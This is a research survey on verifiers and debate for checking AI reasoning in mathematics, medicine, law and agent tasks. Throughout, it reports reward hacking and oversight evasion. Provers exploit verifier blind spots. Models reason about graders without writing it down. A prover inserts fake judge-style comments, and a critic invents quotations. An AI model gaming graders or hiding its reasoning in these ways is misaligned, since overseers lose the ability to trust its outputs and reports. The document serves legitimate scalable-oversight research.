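If provers trained against a universal verifier behave in the same way, the verifier's blind spots matter more than one would expect from its average error rate. A reward-seeking prover will write good arguments where the verifier can tell good from bad, and elsewhere it will write whatever it predicts the verifier will accept. More training problems may not help, because a prover that correctly predicts the verifier's verdicts gets full reward, so training won't correct this behavior.

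### Reasoning that nobody wrote down

Lightman and colleagues argued that rewarding steps is inherently safer than rewarding outcomes, because it directly encourages reasoning that people endorse. This assumes that the written reasoning is faithful, meaning that the written steps are the ones that produced the answer.

Højmark and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a model's written reasoning always shows when it is thinking about the grader. In their tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in their written reasoning in 30% to 32% of cases, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. So in at least 7% of cases, the model acted on the grader without writing about it. They also cite Anthropic's reports on its own models. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled attempts,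 even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unwritten reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers altered the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell, which suggests that the hidden reasoning was affecting its actions.

Rewarding the written steps could make this worse. Kirchner and colleagues warn that pressure on a model's reasoning may teach it to hide its intentions, and suggest letting it think freely and then write a separate justification for the verifier. The translator model follows the same idea. The verifier can then check every step of the justification but has no access to the reasoning before it.

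How a prover found a mathematical proof hardly matters, because a valid proof is valid either way. Kirchner and colleagues accordingly treat checking a solution and explaining how the model reached it as separate goals. How the prover reached its answer matters much more for a treatment plan. Suppose a prover chooses a drug because the patient's notes show that the physician favours it, then supports the choice with ten true sentences about the patient's kidneys and blood pressure. A verifier that checks every step would pass all ten. The sentences may even be enough to justify the plan, but they would be poor evidence of what the prover will recommend when the physician favours the wrong drug.

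## Studies in open-ended fields: medicine, law, research and computer tasks

Outside mathematics, a single piece of work often mixes several kinds of step. Suppose a prover writes this memo about a patient:

1. The patient is 82 and has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes.
2. Apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, lowers the risk of stroke in people with this condition.
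3. She has fallen twice this year, so she is more likely than most patients to bleed seriously on the drug.
4. Even so, in patients like her, the drug prevents more strokes than it causes serious bleeds.
5. Avoiding a stroke is worth the extra risk of bleeding.
6. The usual dose is 5 mg twice a day, so she should take that.

The memo leaves out the patient's weight, which is 52 kg. Apixaban's label halves the dose for patients with this condition who are at least 80 years old and weigh 60 kg or less, so she should take 2.5 mg twice a day.

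| Part of the memo | Kind of step | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Fact to look up | Her medical record |
| Sentence 2 | Fact to look up | Clinical trials and guidelines |
| Sentence 3 | Fact, then inference | Her record for the falls, physicians for the risk |
| Sentence 4 | Inference | Trial results, and physicians' view of whether she resembles the patients in the trials |
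| Sentence 5 | Value judgement | The patient |
| Sentence 6 | Fact, then inference | The drug's label |
| Her weight | Omission | Someone who knows that the dose depends on it |

A verifier that can search the patient's record and the medical literature can use them to settle the facts. For the inferences in sentences 3 and 4, it can use trial results, but it also has to predict what physicians would conclude about this patient. Only the patient can settle sentence 5, so the verifier can at most check whether anyone asked her. The omission is the most dangerous error, and a verifier that checks each sentence separately could easily miss it and approve all six.

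Legal memos also mix facts that anyone can look up, such as the wording of a contract, with matters of judgement, such as whether a supplier's delay was "reasonable".

Sentence 1 can be verified, but it takes work because someone has to open the record, while sentence 5 is non-verifiable. Many studies in medicine and law use only questions with known answers. They can show that a verifier works outside mathematics, but not that it works when nobody knows the answer.

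### Checking facts one at a time

Claim-by-claim fact checking deals with sentences like 1 and 2. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two early systems, FActScore and FacTool, which split an answer into small claims and check each one against evidence from searches or other tools. SAFE, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, did this with Google searches. It agreed with crowdsourced human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators.

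That test treated human annotators' judgments and search results as the correct answers, and its claims could be verified, though doing so took a lot of work. The method doesn't test whether a conclusion follows from the facts. Every fact in the memo about apixaban is correct, so a fact checker could give it a perfect score even though the dose is twice what it should be.

### Step verifiers for law and medicine

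A step verifier also has to judge the inferences. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether verifiers trained on mathematics can do this in other subjects, using college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. A small model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and the verifier's scores determined how much each solution counted in a vote on the answer. With a strong mathematics verifier, the weighted vote beat a simple majority vote by 4.8 percentage points in mathematics, but by only 0.3 in philosophy and 0.2 in history.

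They then trained their own verifier, VersaPRM, on about 84,000 solutions from all 14 subjects. In law, its weighted vote beat a simple majority vote by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the mathematics verifier. A verifier trained on a random mixture of subjects did better than one trained on the same amount of mathematics data, and was slightly better even at mathematics.

This is encouraging, but the labels depended on an answer key, which lawyers don't have for real questions. A larger model looked for the first bad step in each solution, and its instructions included the correct answer. The researchers reviewed a sample by hand and agreed with the model on 83% of the solutions it had passed and 70% of those it had flagged. They then removed the correct answer and the definitions of good and bad steps from the instructions. Agreement on the first group fell to 7%, so the model must have rejected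 nearly all the solutions that the researchers considered sound. Because they removed both at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

The definition of a bad step is also a problem for open-ended work, because a step counted as bad if it contradicted the known answer or took a lot of effort to verify. Sentence 4 of the memo might count as bad just because checking it means reading several trials. Zeng and colleagues used VersaPRM only to choose among solutions or guide a search for them, and left open whether it would work as a training reward.

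In *Med-PRM*, Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025) retrieve passages from clinical guidelines and research for every medical question. A large model uses these passages and the correct answer to label each step of a solution. A verifier trained on these labels receives the passages but not the answer, and gives each solution the score of its worst step. Creating the training data cost less than $20.

Across seven medical tests, selecting answers by a vote weighted with Med-PRM's scores gave an average accuracy of 73.5%. The same method with MedS3, a medical verifier trained on labels from continuations, gave 71.1%. Two of the tests asked for a diagnosis without listing options. Med-PRM scored higher on one (79.4% against 74.8%) and lower on the other (52.5% against 55.0%). Even these cases had known diagnoses, and another language model marked the answers, so the answers could be verified, but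 doing so took more work.

Better answers are only indirect evidence that a verifier finds wrong steps. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether verifiers find them. They took correct reasoning about medical questions and had language models insert 14 kinds of errors, such as a wrong number or an invented test result. Eighty-six physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test contains 13,000 pieces of reasoning, half of them sound, with a label on each of the 113,910 steps. In one example, the reasoning relies on an invented blood test and still reaches the right diagnosis.

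GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 general and medical models that had no training for the test. It caught 79% of the wrong steps but, judging by the published scores, flagged about a quarter of the correct steps in flawed reasoning. A small model that Zheng and colleagues trained for the task caught 76% of the wrong steps and flagged only 5% of the correct ones. The small model raised a false alarm in 2% of the sound solutions. At that rate, an argument of about 200 steps, made by joining 23 sound solutions, would pass its check about 63% of the time, assuming false alarms are independent.

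The trained verifier was much better at some errors than others:

| Error inserted into the reasoning | Share of these steps caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 97.5% |
| Other possibilities dismissed | 96.8% |
| Safety check removed | 68.8% |
| Medical fact replaced with a false one | 67.2% |
| Necessary earlier step deleted | 53.4% |

Two of the three weakest results are for omissions, as in the memo about apixaban. The third is for false medical facts, which a small model may not detect from memory. Looking up the correct facts, as Med-PRM does, might help more than further training.

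These figures are probably optimistic, because the verifier had trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test, and a prover's own mistakes may be less regular.

The best verifier trained on mathematics caught only 32% of the wrong steps in this test. The medical verifier did better on mathematics. It scored 55.3 on ProcessBench without any training on mathematical step labels, close to the 56.5 of a model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. But a Llama model given the same medical training scored only 25.2, so the skill doesn't carry over reliably. A developer would have to measure a verifier's error rates separately in every field.

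### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria against which a judge scores a whole answer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and used them to train a prover. In the simplest version, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

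Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, and important criteria have a weight of 0.7. Suppose the rubric for the memo has two essential criteria, recommending a drug that prevents clots and adjusting the dose for age and weight. It also has one important criterion, considering her falls. The memo recommends such a drug and considers her falls but doesn't adjust the dose, so its reward is 1.7/2.7, or 63%.

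The rubric penalises the missing weight, an omission that judging the six sentences one at a time could miss. But a rubric only covers what its writer thought of, and an answer can meet every criterion through bad reasoning. In the version that worked best, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single score from 1 to 10, without a separate verdict on each criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues tested their provers on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. This table shows how the results depended on what the judge had during training:

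| What the judge had besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric alone helped about as much as a reference answer alone. Using both gave the best result, but someone had to produce a good answer before training began. This takes much less work than labelling millions of attempts, but it is harder where experts disagree about what a good answer is.

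The study used physicians' criteria as the ground truth, which is reasonable for medical advice that has no single correct answer. However, GPT-4o mini judged the answers in both training and testing, so the prover may partly have learned to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly.

The evidence about research is weaker. Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train another prover on about 20,000 science questions, and its accuracy on GPQA Diamond was up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than with direct scoring. But GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so it doesn't measure whether a model can judge a research proposal or tell whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

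*FaithMed* (2026) applies rubrics to individual steps of medical reasoning. Its yes-or-no criteria follow the principles of evidence-based medicine, such as finding evidence, appraising it and applying it to the patient. To shorten the list, the system removes criteria that nearly every solution meets. Removing them could eliminate a vital check, such as asking about allergies, unless the medical expert who edits the final list restores it.

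### Verifiers for agents

An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by using software. It leaves behind files, bookings or database entries, so a verifier can often inspect these results as well as the agent's account of them.

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, describe a system from Microsoft Research called the Universal Verifier. It has no stated connection with OpenAI's system, and its range is tasks on websites, such as booking a table. It works as follows:

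1. A language model writes criteria from the task description, before seeing what the agent did.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion, then studies the most relevant ones for each.
3. It awards points for each criterion, and deducts some for side effects that nobody requested, such as an extra item in the basket.
4. It decides separately whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

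The points give a process score, and the last decision gives an outcome score. An agent that finds the right product but gets stuck at a login page can earn full marks for process and still fail on outcome. The system looks at every screenshot, but it scores progress on parts of the task rather than judging each step.

Human annotators stood in for the truth. To measure agreement, Rosset and colleagues used Cohen's κ, which corrects for luck:

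κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

κ measures agreement, where 0 is the level expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On 106 runs that an outside firm labelled, κ for outcomes was 0.58 between the verifier and the annotators, and 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. The verifier accepted 8% of the runs that people considered failures and rejected 31% of those they considered successes. On 140 runs labelled in-house, it accepted only 1% of the failures, but its designers had used those runs to improve it.

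So the verifier is fairly sound but often rejects good work. This is acceptable for choosing training examples, because a developer can discard some good runs, but it would annoy a user who had to check every rejection. The tasks lie between the two kinds of field, because anyone with access can check whether a booking exists, but whether a user who asked for one booking website would accept another depends on their preferences.

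Careful checking of this kind takes a lot of computation. *VeriCUA* (2026), another verifier for computer tasks, makes tens of calls to models and tools for each run, while a simple judge makes one. VeriCUA gives no verdict on a requirement when the recording contains no evidence about it.

Agent-as-a-Verifier, by Sun and colleagues, goes further by running its own checks. It is a successor to the claim-by-claim fact checkers. One model turns the agent's work into claims and records which ones depend on which others. A second model reads the task but not the agent's account, and lists the requirements a successful result must meet, so the agent can't replace the goal with an easier one. Other models propose checks, run them on the finished files and review the evidence. A fixed rule combines the results, and if a check fails to run, the claim stays unverified.

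They tested it on 89 command-line tasks with five recorded runs each, where the verifier had to pick a successful run. It did so on 80 tasks, compared with 74 for a scorer that used the same model but only read the recordings. The highest possible score was 86, because three tasks had no successful run. The scoring may favour the new system, though. A pick counted as correct if any of the runs tied for first place was successful, and the new system is more likely to produce ties because it has only five possible verdicts rather than fine-grained scores.

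The benchmark's own tests served as the ground truth, so these tasks could be verified, even if doing so took a lot of work. Sun and colleagues also report finding runs that had wrongly passed those tests. Under their unusual rule for the final verdict, a wrong claim in the agent's argument doesn't count against a result that meets every requirement. This makes sense for a program that anyone can run, but it would be a bad rule for the apixaban memo, which we have to judge mostly by its argument.

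In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a written policy, such as a telecom company's handbook, into small programs that each check one rule. While an agent works, the system extracts the facts these programs need. If the agent breaks a rule, the system returns it to an earlier point with an explanation. After too many failed corrections, the system gives no answer. In a more rigorous version, Lean proves that each program matches a formal statement of its rule, so people only have to review the formal statements.

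On a set of telecom tasks, this raised the completion rate of a small open model from 32% to 87%. Any answer the system gives is guaranteed to satisfy all the programs, unless the system extracted a fact incorrectly. But the guarantee is only useful if the policy contains rules that are specific enough to check. For example, a hospital could catch the error in the memo with a rule against prescribing apixaban without recording the patient's weight. Bhat and colleagues give "prioritize customer satisfaction" as an example of a guideline that is hard to check.

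The completion rate also doesn't cover everything the policy requires. One rule lists the checks an agent must make before changing a customer's data plan, but the score depends only on whether the agent makes the right change.

### Whether training on checkable tasks is enough

If training on mathematics also improved a model's open-ended work, we might not need a verifier for that work. Yin and colleagues trained copies of one small model on either mathematics or conversation. Before training, the model won 4.3% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended conversation. Training on mathematics alone improved that score about 45% as much as training on conversation did, and about 71% as much on another conversation test.

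They also varied the questions and the reward separately, with these results on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training questions | Final answer checked against a key | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 29.9% | 34.3% |
| Many subjects | 35.1% | 47.8% |
| Conversation | No key exists | 61.2% |

Both the questions and the reward matter. Adding more questions with answer keys doesn't seem to close the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many scored only 30.3%. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining answer keys for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

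Yin and colleagues used another language model's preferences as the ground truth in their tests. A different judge produced the same ranking, but the reward model had also learned to predict preferences, which gave the last column an advantage. None of the provers trained on verdicts about steps, so the experiment doesn't show what step checking would add.

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to make open-ended answers checkable by comparing them with reference answers. Their system extracts keywords from a reference and finds the longest list of them that appears in the same order in the new answer. It divides the length of this list by the number of keywords in the reference or the new answer, whichever has more. Small programs also check stylistic features such as length.

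Suppose the keywords for our patient are "atrial fibrillation", "apixaban", "2.5 mg" and "weight". The memo contains the first two and gets a score of 0.5 for content. An answer that reads "She has atrial fibrillation, but apixaban at 2.5 mg is wrong whatever her weight" contains all four in order and gets 1.0, although it rejects the correct treatment.

On average, this crude check still works well as a training reward. A small model trained with it averaged 31.1 on five tests of open-ended tasks, compared with 28.8 when trained with a learned reward model and 28.3 with a judge using rubrics. But the reference answers came from GPT-4o mini, so the reward measures how closely an answer resembles GPT-4o mini's. A model trained to imitate ten times as many of those answers scored nearly as high, at 30.5.

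A game can also supply a checkable result. *走出数学与代码，大模型还能自我进化吗？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, describes SpyRL, a method in which several players perform the same task, such as summarising a document. One player, the spy, gets a version of the document with important parts missing. The players then read each other's summaries and vote on who the spy is. The system has a record of who the spy is, so it can score the votes exactly. It also gives a lower reward to a player whose summary attracted suspicion.

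Ten doctoral students compared 400 pieces of creative writing without knowing which model had written them. On one of two collections of prompts, they preferred the trained model's writing to the original model's in 80% of cases. This is better evidence than another model's opinion, but it only shows which writing the students preferred. The game rewards writing that looks well informed, which may be enough for a story, but a treatment plan that looks well informed can still have the wrong dose.

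### Agreement or truth

In all these studies, researchers have no answer key and can only compare a verifier's verdicts with someone else's. A high score therefore shows that the verdicts agree, but they may still be wrong. In 1980, for example, most physicians believed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. A verifier trained on their verdicts would have rejected the claim that bacteria cause most ulcers, and its score would have gone up as a result.

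The way researchers build a test can make this worse. When two physicians labelled the same reasoning for MedPRMBench, they agreed on 84.7% of the steps (κ = 0.69). Zheng and colleagues then accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three language models supported it, which led them to discard 1,600 of almost 15,000 cases. Some of those corrections were probably mistakes, but in others the physician may have been right and the models wrong. A verifier's score on the remaining cases is weak evidence of how it would handle the discarded ones.

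The best reply is that a verifier can give reasons that people can check. The SAFE researchers rechecked cases where the system and the annotators disagreed, and usually found that the annotators were wrong. In a similar test by Rosset and colleagues, outside annotators judged each run on their own, then saw the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure, after the verifier identified a problem they had missed. The verifier couldn't have corrected these judgements if it had only learned to copy people's first impressions.

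This reply is convincing when the verifier's reason points to evidence. If a verifier points out that the patient weighs 52 kg and quotes the drug's label, a physician can confirm the error in a minute. People may defer to a confident explanation, though, so the reply is less convincing when the reason is itself a judgement. Agreement between the annotators and the Universal Verifier rose from κ = 0.39 to 0.63 once the annotators saw its reasoning, but the experiment doesn't show how often they would have accepted a wrong explanation.

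For sentence 4 of the memo, a verifier could report that seven in ten physicians would accept the inference, which is more useful than a plain pass when experts are divided. Agreement can be the right target in parts of law, since whether a delay was "reasonable" depends largely on what courts would accept. It is the wrong target for sentence 5, because the patient could refuse the drug even if every physician thought the extra risk of bleeding was worth taking.

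## Experiments with judges: debate, single advisers and step-by-step critique

When a verifier explains why it rejected a treatment plan, someone still has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Since 2019, researchers have studied decisions like this by giving a judge, either a person or a fairly weak model, a question that the judge can't answer reliably alone. More capable people or models then argue about the question, and the researchers, who know the answer, count how often the judge gets it right.

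### How dishonest debaters fooled human judges

The physics debates that led to the discovery of obfuscated arguments began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the early rounds, which used questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts.

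An honest debater defended the right answer, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. But the early debates were unreliable even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, or pretend not to understand it and ask another. Judges then lost track of which objections the debater had answered.

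Some dishonest arguments contained only true claims but broke the problem down in a misleading way. In the ice cube problem, the water level stays the same when the ice melts, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water. But a debater could truthfully say that the bubble makes the cube float higher, that the bubble contains no water and that the air escapes when the ice melts, and the judge might then conclude that the level falls. A verifier that checked those three claims would pass them all. To catch the error, it would also have to check whether the conclusion follows from them.

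The team then made the debaters narrow their dispute to a single claim. But it is hard to state an unfamiliar idea precisely in 250 characters, so the dishonest debater could claim to have meant whatever was most convenient. To prevent this, the team let each debater question copies of the other that couldn't communicate, and show the judge any contradictions. With people, they approximated this by using teams of two. This seemed to help, but it didn't solve the problem of arguments too large for either debater to understand. This was small-scale design work, so it is good evidence of how judges fail but not of how often they do.

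### Hidden text and the single adviser

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got much better results with a different task in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their judges chose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, had the full story and could show the judge short quotations that software confirmed were genuine.

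For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, a set-up the researchers call consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half. An adviser could write twice as much per turn as a debater, so a round had the same maximum length in both set-ups.

Judges decided when to stop. If a judge ended with probability p on the right answer after choosing to continue t times, the score was

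log₂(p) − 0.05t.

If a judge already assigns a probability of 80% to the right answer, another round is worth the penalty only if it raises that probability to about 83%. The rule therefore rewards judges for being accurate without reading the whole story bit by bit over many rounds.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to one adviser, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater might have found. In 52% of the wrong verdicts with an adviser, the adviser had obscured the evidence, which a more skilled adviser would presumably do better. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, there was no difference between the two set-ups.

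Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 arguments and a second model picked the most persuasive. The judges scored as follows:

| Help for the judge | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
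| Debate | 88% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judges more accurate, while more persuasive advisers made them less accurate. This is encouraging for debate, because training a debater to win will also make it more persuasive. Picking the best of 16 arguments selects only mildly for persuasiveness. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters, which raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points.

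But the single adviser is a weak baseline for debate. If the adviser's side is assigned at random, a judge who always believes it scores 50%, close to the model judges' 54%. If the adviser chose its own answer and were right 90% of the time, the same judge would score 90%. Zhang and colleagues note that people ordinarily use a chatbot as a single adviser, and that the chatbot is usually meant to answer correctly. A fairer baseline, called open consultancy, therefore lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the strongest baseline in the self-play study was a "double consultancy", which gives the judge separate arguments for both answers. Comparing debate with this baseline tests how much the debaters' replies to each other add.

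### When the judge can see everything

Hiding the story also gives debaters an easy way to help, since they can quote the sentence that settles the question. A judge reading a mathematical proof already has the full text but may not understand it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiments to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, with models as judges. Debate beat the randomly assigned adviser on every task, but where nothing was hidden, it didn't consistently beat a judge that answered without help.

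Debate is well supported as a way to get evidence from people or models who have it. When every step is being checked, however, the whole argument is usually visible from the start, and the results depend much more on who is criticising and who is judging.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied this with programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution. In debate, a critic (the same model in another role) agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The baseline was an adviser that argued for its own solution. They scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. They also examined whether judges that reached correct verdicts had worked through the problem or only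 summarised what they had read.

| Strong model and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked the work, with an adviser | Judge checked the work, in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

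The first gain shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two are indistinguishable from zero. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often stopped checking when it had a critic. This explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

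In the three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within three points of the critic's, so the judge had in effect adopted the critic's verdicts. A developer who trusted the critic could use it directly as the verifier. The judge is useful if the critic might be dishonest, but nobody had trained these critics to win, so the experiment hardly tests whether the judge would resist a dishonest one.

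### Critiques without a debate

Further rounds of argument added almost nothing in that experiment. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94% to 99% of cases. If one critique gives nearly all the benefit, it takes less work to have a model write a critique and let a person or another model decide.

OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model it introduced in 2024 to help people find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The main difficulty was that CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. A critic that lists more possible problems usually finds more real ones but also invents more, so its designers have to balance missed errors against false alarms. People working with CriticGPT caught more bugs than people working alone, and reported fewer invented ones than CriticGPT did by itself. They helped mostly by discarding false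 alarms, as DeepSeek's meta-verifier also does.

An unreliable assistant can help even without writing a formal critique. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people who could chat with a model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. But people can confirm a reported bug much more easily than a disputed judgement in a legal opinion.

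### People with opinions of their own

Judges in real disputes often start with a view. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied such judges using claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate between models, but fell slightly, to 60.0%, after advice from a single adviser.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used obscure scientific topics such as mirror life, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides of the debates. About half of the 507 participants started with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but 57.6% isn't much better than tossing a coin. The percentages imply groups of only about 90 and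 80 people, so the gap between the two final scores could easily be due to chance.

Model judges varied much more. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but reduced that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. This variation is a bigger concern for a universal verifier than the modest human result, because models would have to give nearly all the verdicts in a training run.

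Adding more judges improved accuracy for people but not for models. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy reached 65.3%. Discussion among the human judges did not improve accuracy. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it more often than a judge that alone had the wrong answer corrected it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern, which is another reason not to build a panel from copies of one verifier.

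### Training the prover against a debate

In all but one of these experiments, the debaters were not trained to win debates. To get some idea of the effect of training while using fewer resources, the research group Arcadia Alignment generated 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and picked those that the judge scored highly. On programming problems, selecting more strongly for the judge's approval made the chosen solutions worse. Adding a critic fixed this, but selecting the most effective critiques did not clearly improve the results further.

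Arcadia Alignment also gave the prover extra thinking tokens to match the length of the debate. Debate still did better on programming and visual puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs in Lean. The critics couldn't reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge had stopped believing them. A verifier could lose a judge's trust in the same way if it raises a false alarm on step 12 before correctly flagging step 57.

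In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In debate, Gemini 2.5 Flash learned to play both the prover, which wrote the solutions, and a critic, whose reward rose as the prover's fell. The researchers used answer keys to measure the results but not for training.

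Without a critic, the prover learned to fool the judge by writing comments made to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. The best accuracy on new problems was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% for a prover trained on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, because a developer without an answer key cannot know when to stop training.

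The critic also learned to mislead the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards length. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this but left little space to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did, because objecting brought a higher reward. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its room to reason, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the prover reply offset much of the harm.

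To make the solution easier to check, Kenton and colleagues also required the prover to write numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could go through them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly. The researchers suspect that the format interfered with the prover's reasoning, and the result is fair evidence against forcing a prover to write in short steps. It is very weak evidence about a verifier that judges each step, because the judge still gave a single verdict on the final answer and the prover got no score for individual steps.

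### The comparison that nobody has made

Nobody appears to have compared debate with every-step checking at equal compute, or to have run prover-estimator debate with real models. Most debates that researchers have run are much looser than the ones in the theorems. Anthropic (2023), for example, describes a design in which the judge weighs the entire argument rather than a single disputed point. Such experiments can show that an opponent helps, but not that a judge can safely check only one step out of 200.

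Existing comparisons with matched compute address other questions. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge a second adviser to match the critic's compute, but this didn't close the gap on the programming problems. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) held the number of tokens equal and found that having a group of models discuss a question and then vote did slightly worse than sampling one model repeatedly. This kind of group discussion is also called debate, but it has no judge. *Temporal Consistency for LLM Reasoning Process Error Identification* (2025) adapted it to find the first wrong step in a solution, though the paper notes that the method wasn't designed for that task.

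A direct test would give both protocols the same arguments, half of them sound and half with one flaw in a known place, and give the judge the same budget in each. For our 200-step argument of 20,000 tokens, that budget might equal reading 40,000 tokens, with each written token again counting as eight read ones. A judge that reads the whole argument could then write 2,500 tokens, or about 12 per step. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge might read 2,500 tokens (the disputed step, the earlier steps it uses and the objection) and could then write nearly 4,700 about that one step.

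This comparison favours debate because it doesn't count the work of the opponent, which also has to read the whole argument. That is reasonable if the judge is a physician whose time is scarce. If the judge is another model, the experiment should also match the total number of tokens, giving the every-step verifier the tokens that the opponent uses in debate. The results of the two methods would then probably be much closer.

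Preparing the arguments would take a lot of work. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a protocol that misses 10% of flaws and one that misses 15%, researchers would need about 700 flawed arguments for each protocol, or somewhat fewer if both were tested on the same ones. At the pace of Hard2Verify's annotators, labelling 700 nine-step solutions would take 1,750 hours, and such short solutions wouldn't show much of a saving anyway. Starting with long proofs that Lean has confirmed and planting one error in each would take less work, though planted errors may be easier to find than a prover's own. Some of the arguments should also contain omissions, or true claims arranged like those about the ice cube, because a test made only of wrong steps would favour the verifier that looks for wrong steps.

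The second half of the experiment would train one prover against each protocol, starting from the same model and using the same amount of computation. Because the opponent in debate learns along with the prover, the every-step verifier should get regular retraining too. Otherwise, the test would mostly measure the advantage of having an opponent that adapts. Experts would periodically check a sample of the accepted arguments from scratch to see whether missed errors were increasing. Swapping the provers at the end would show whether a prover that had learned to get past one protocol could also get past the other.

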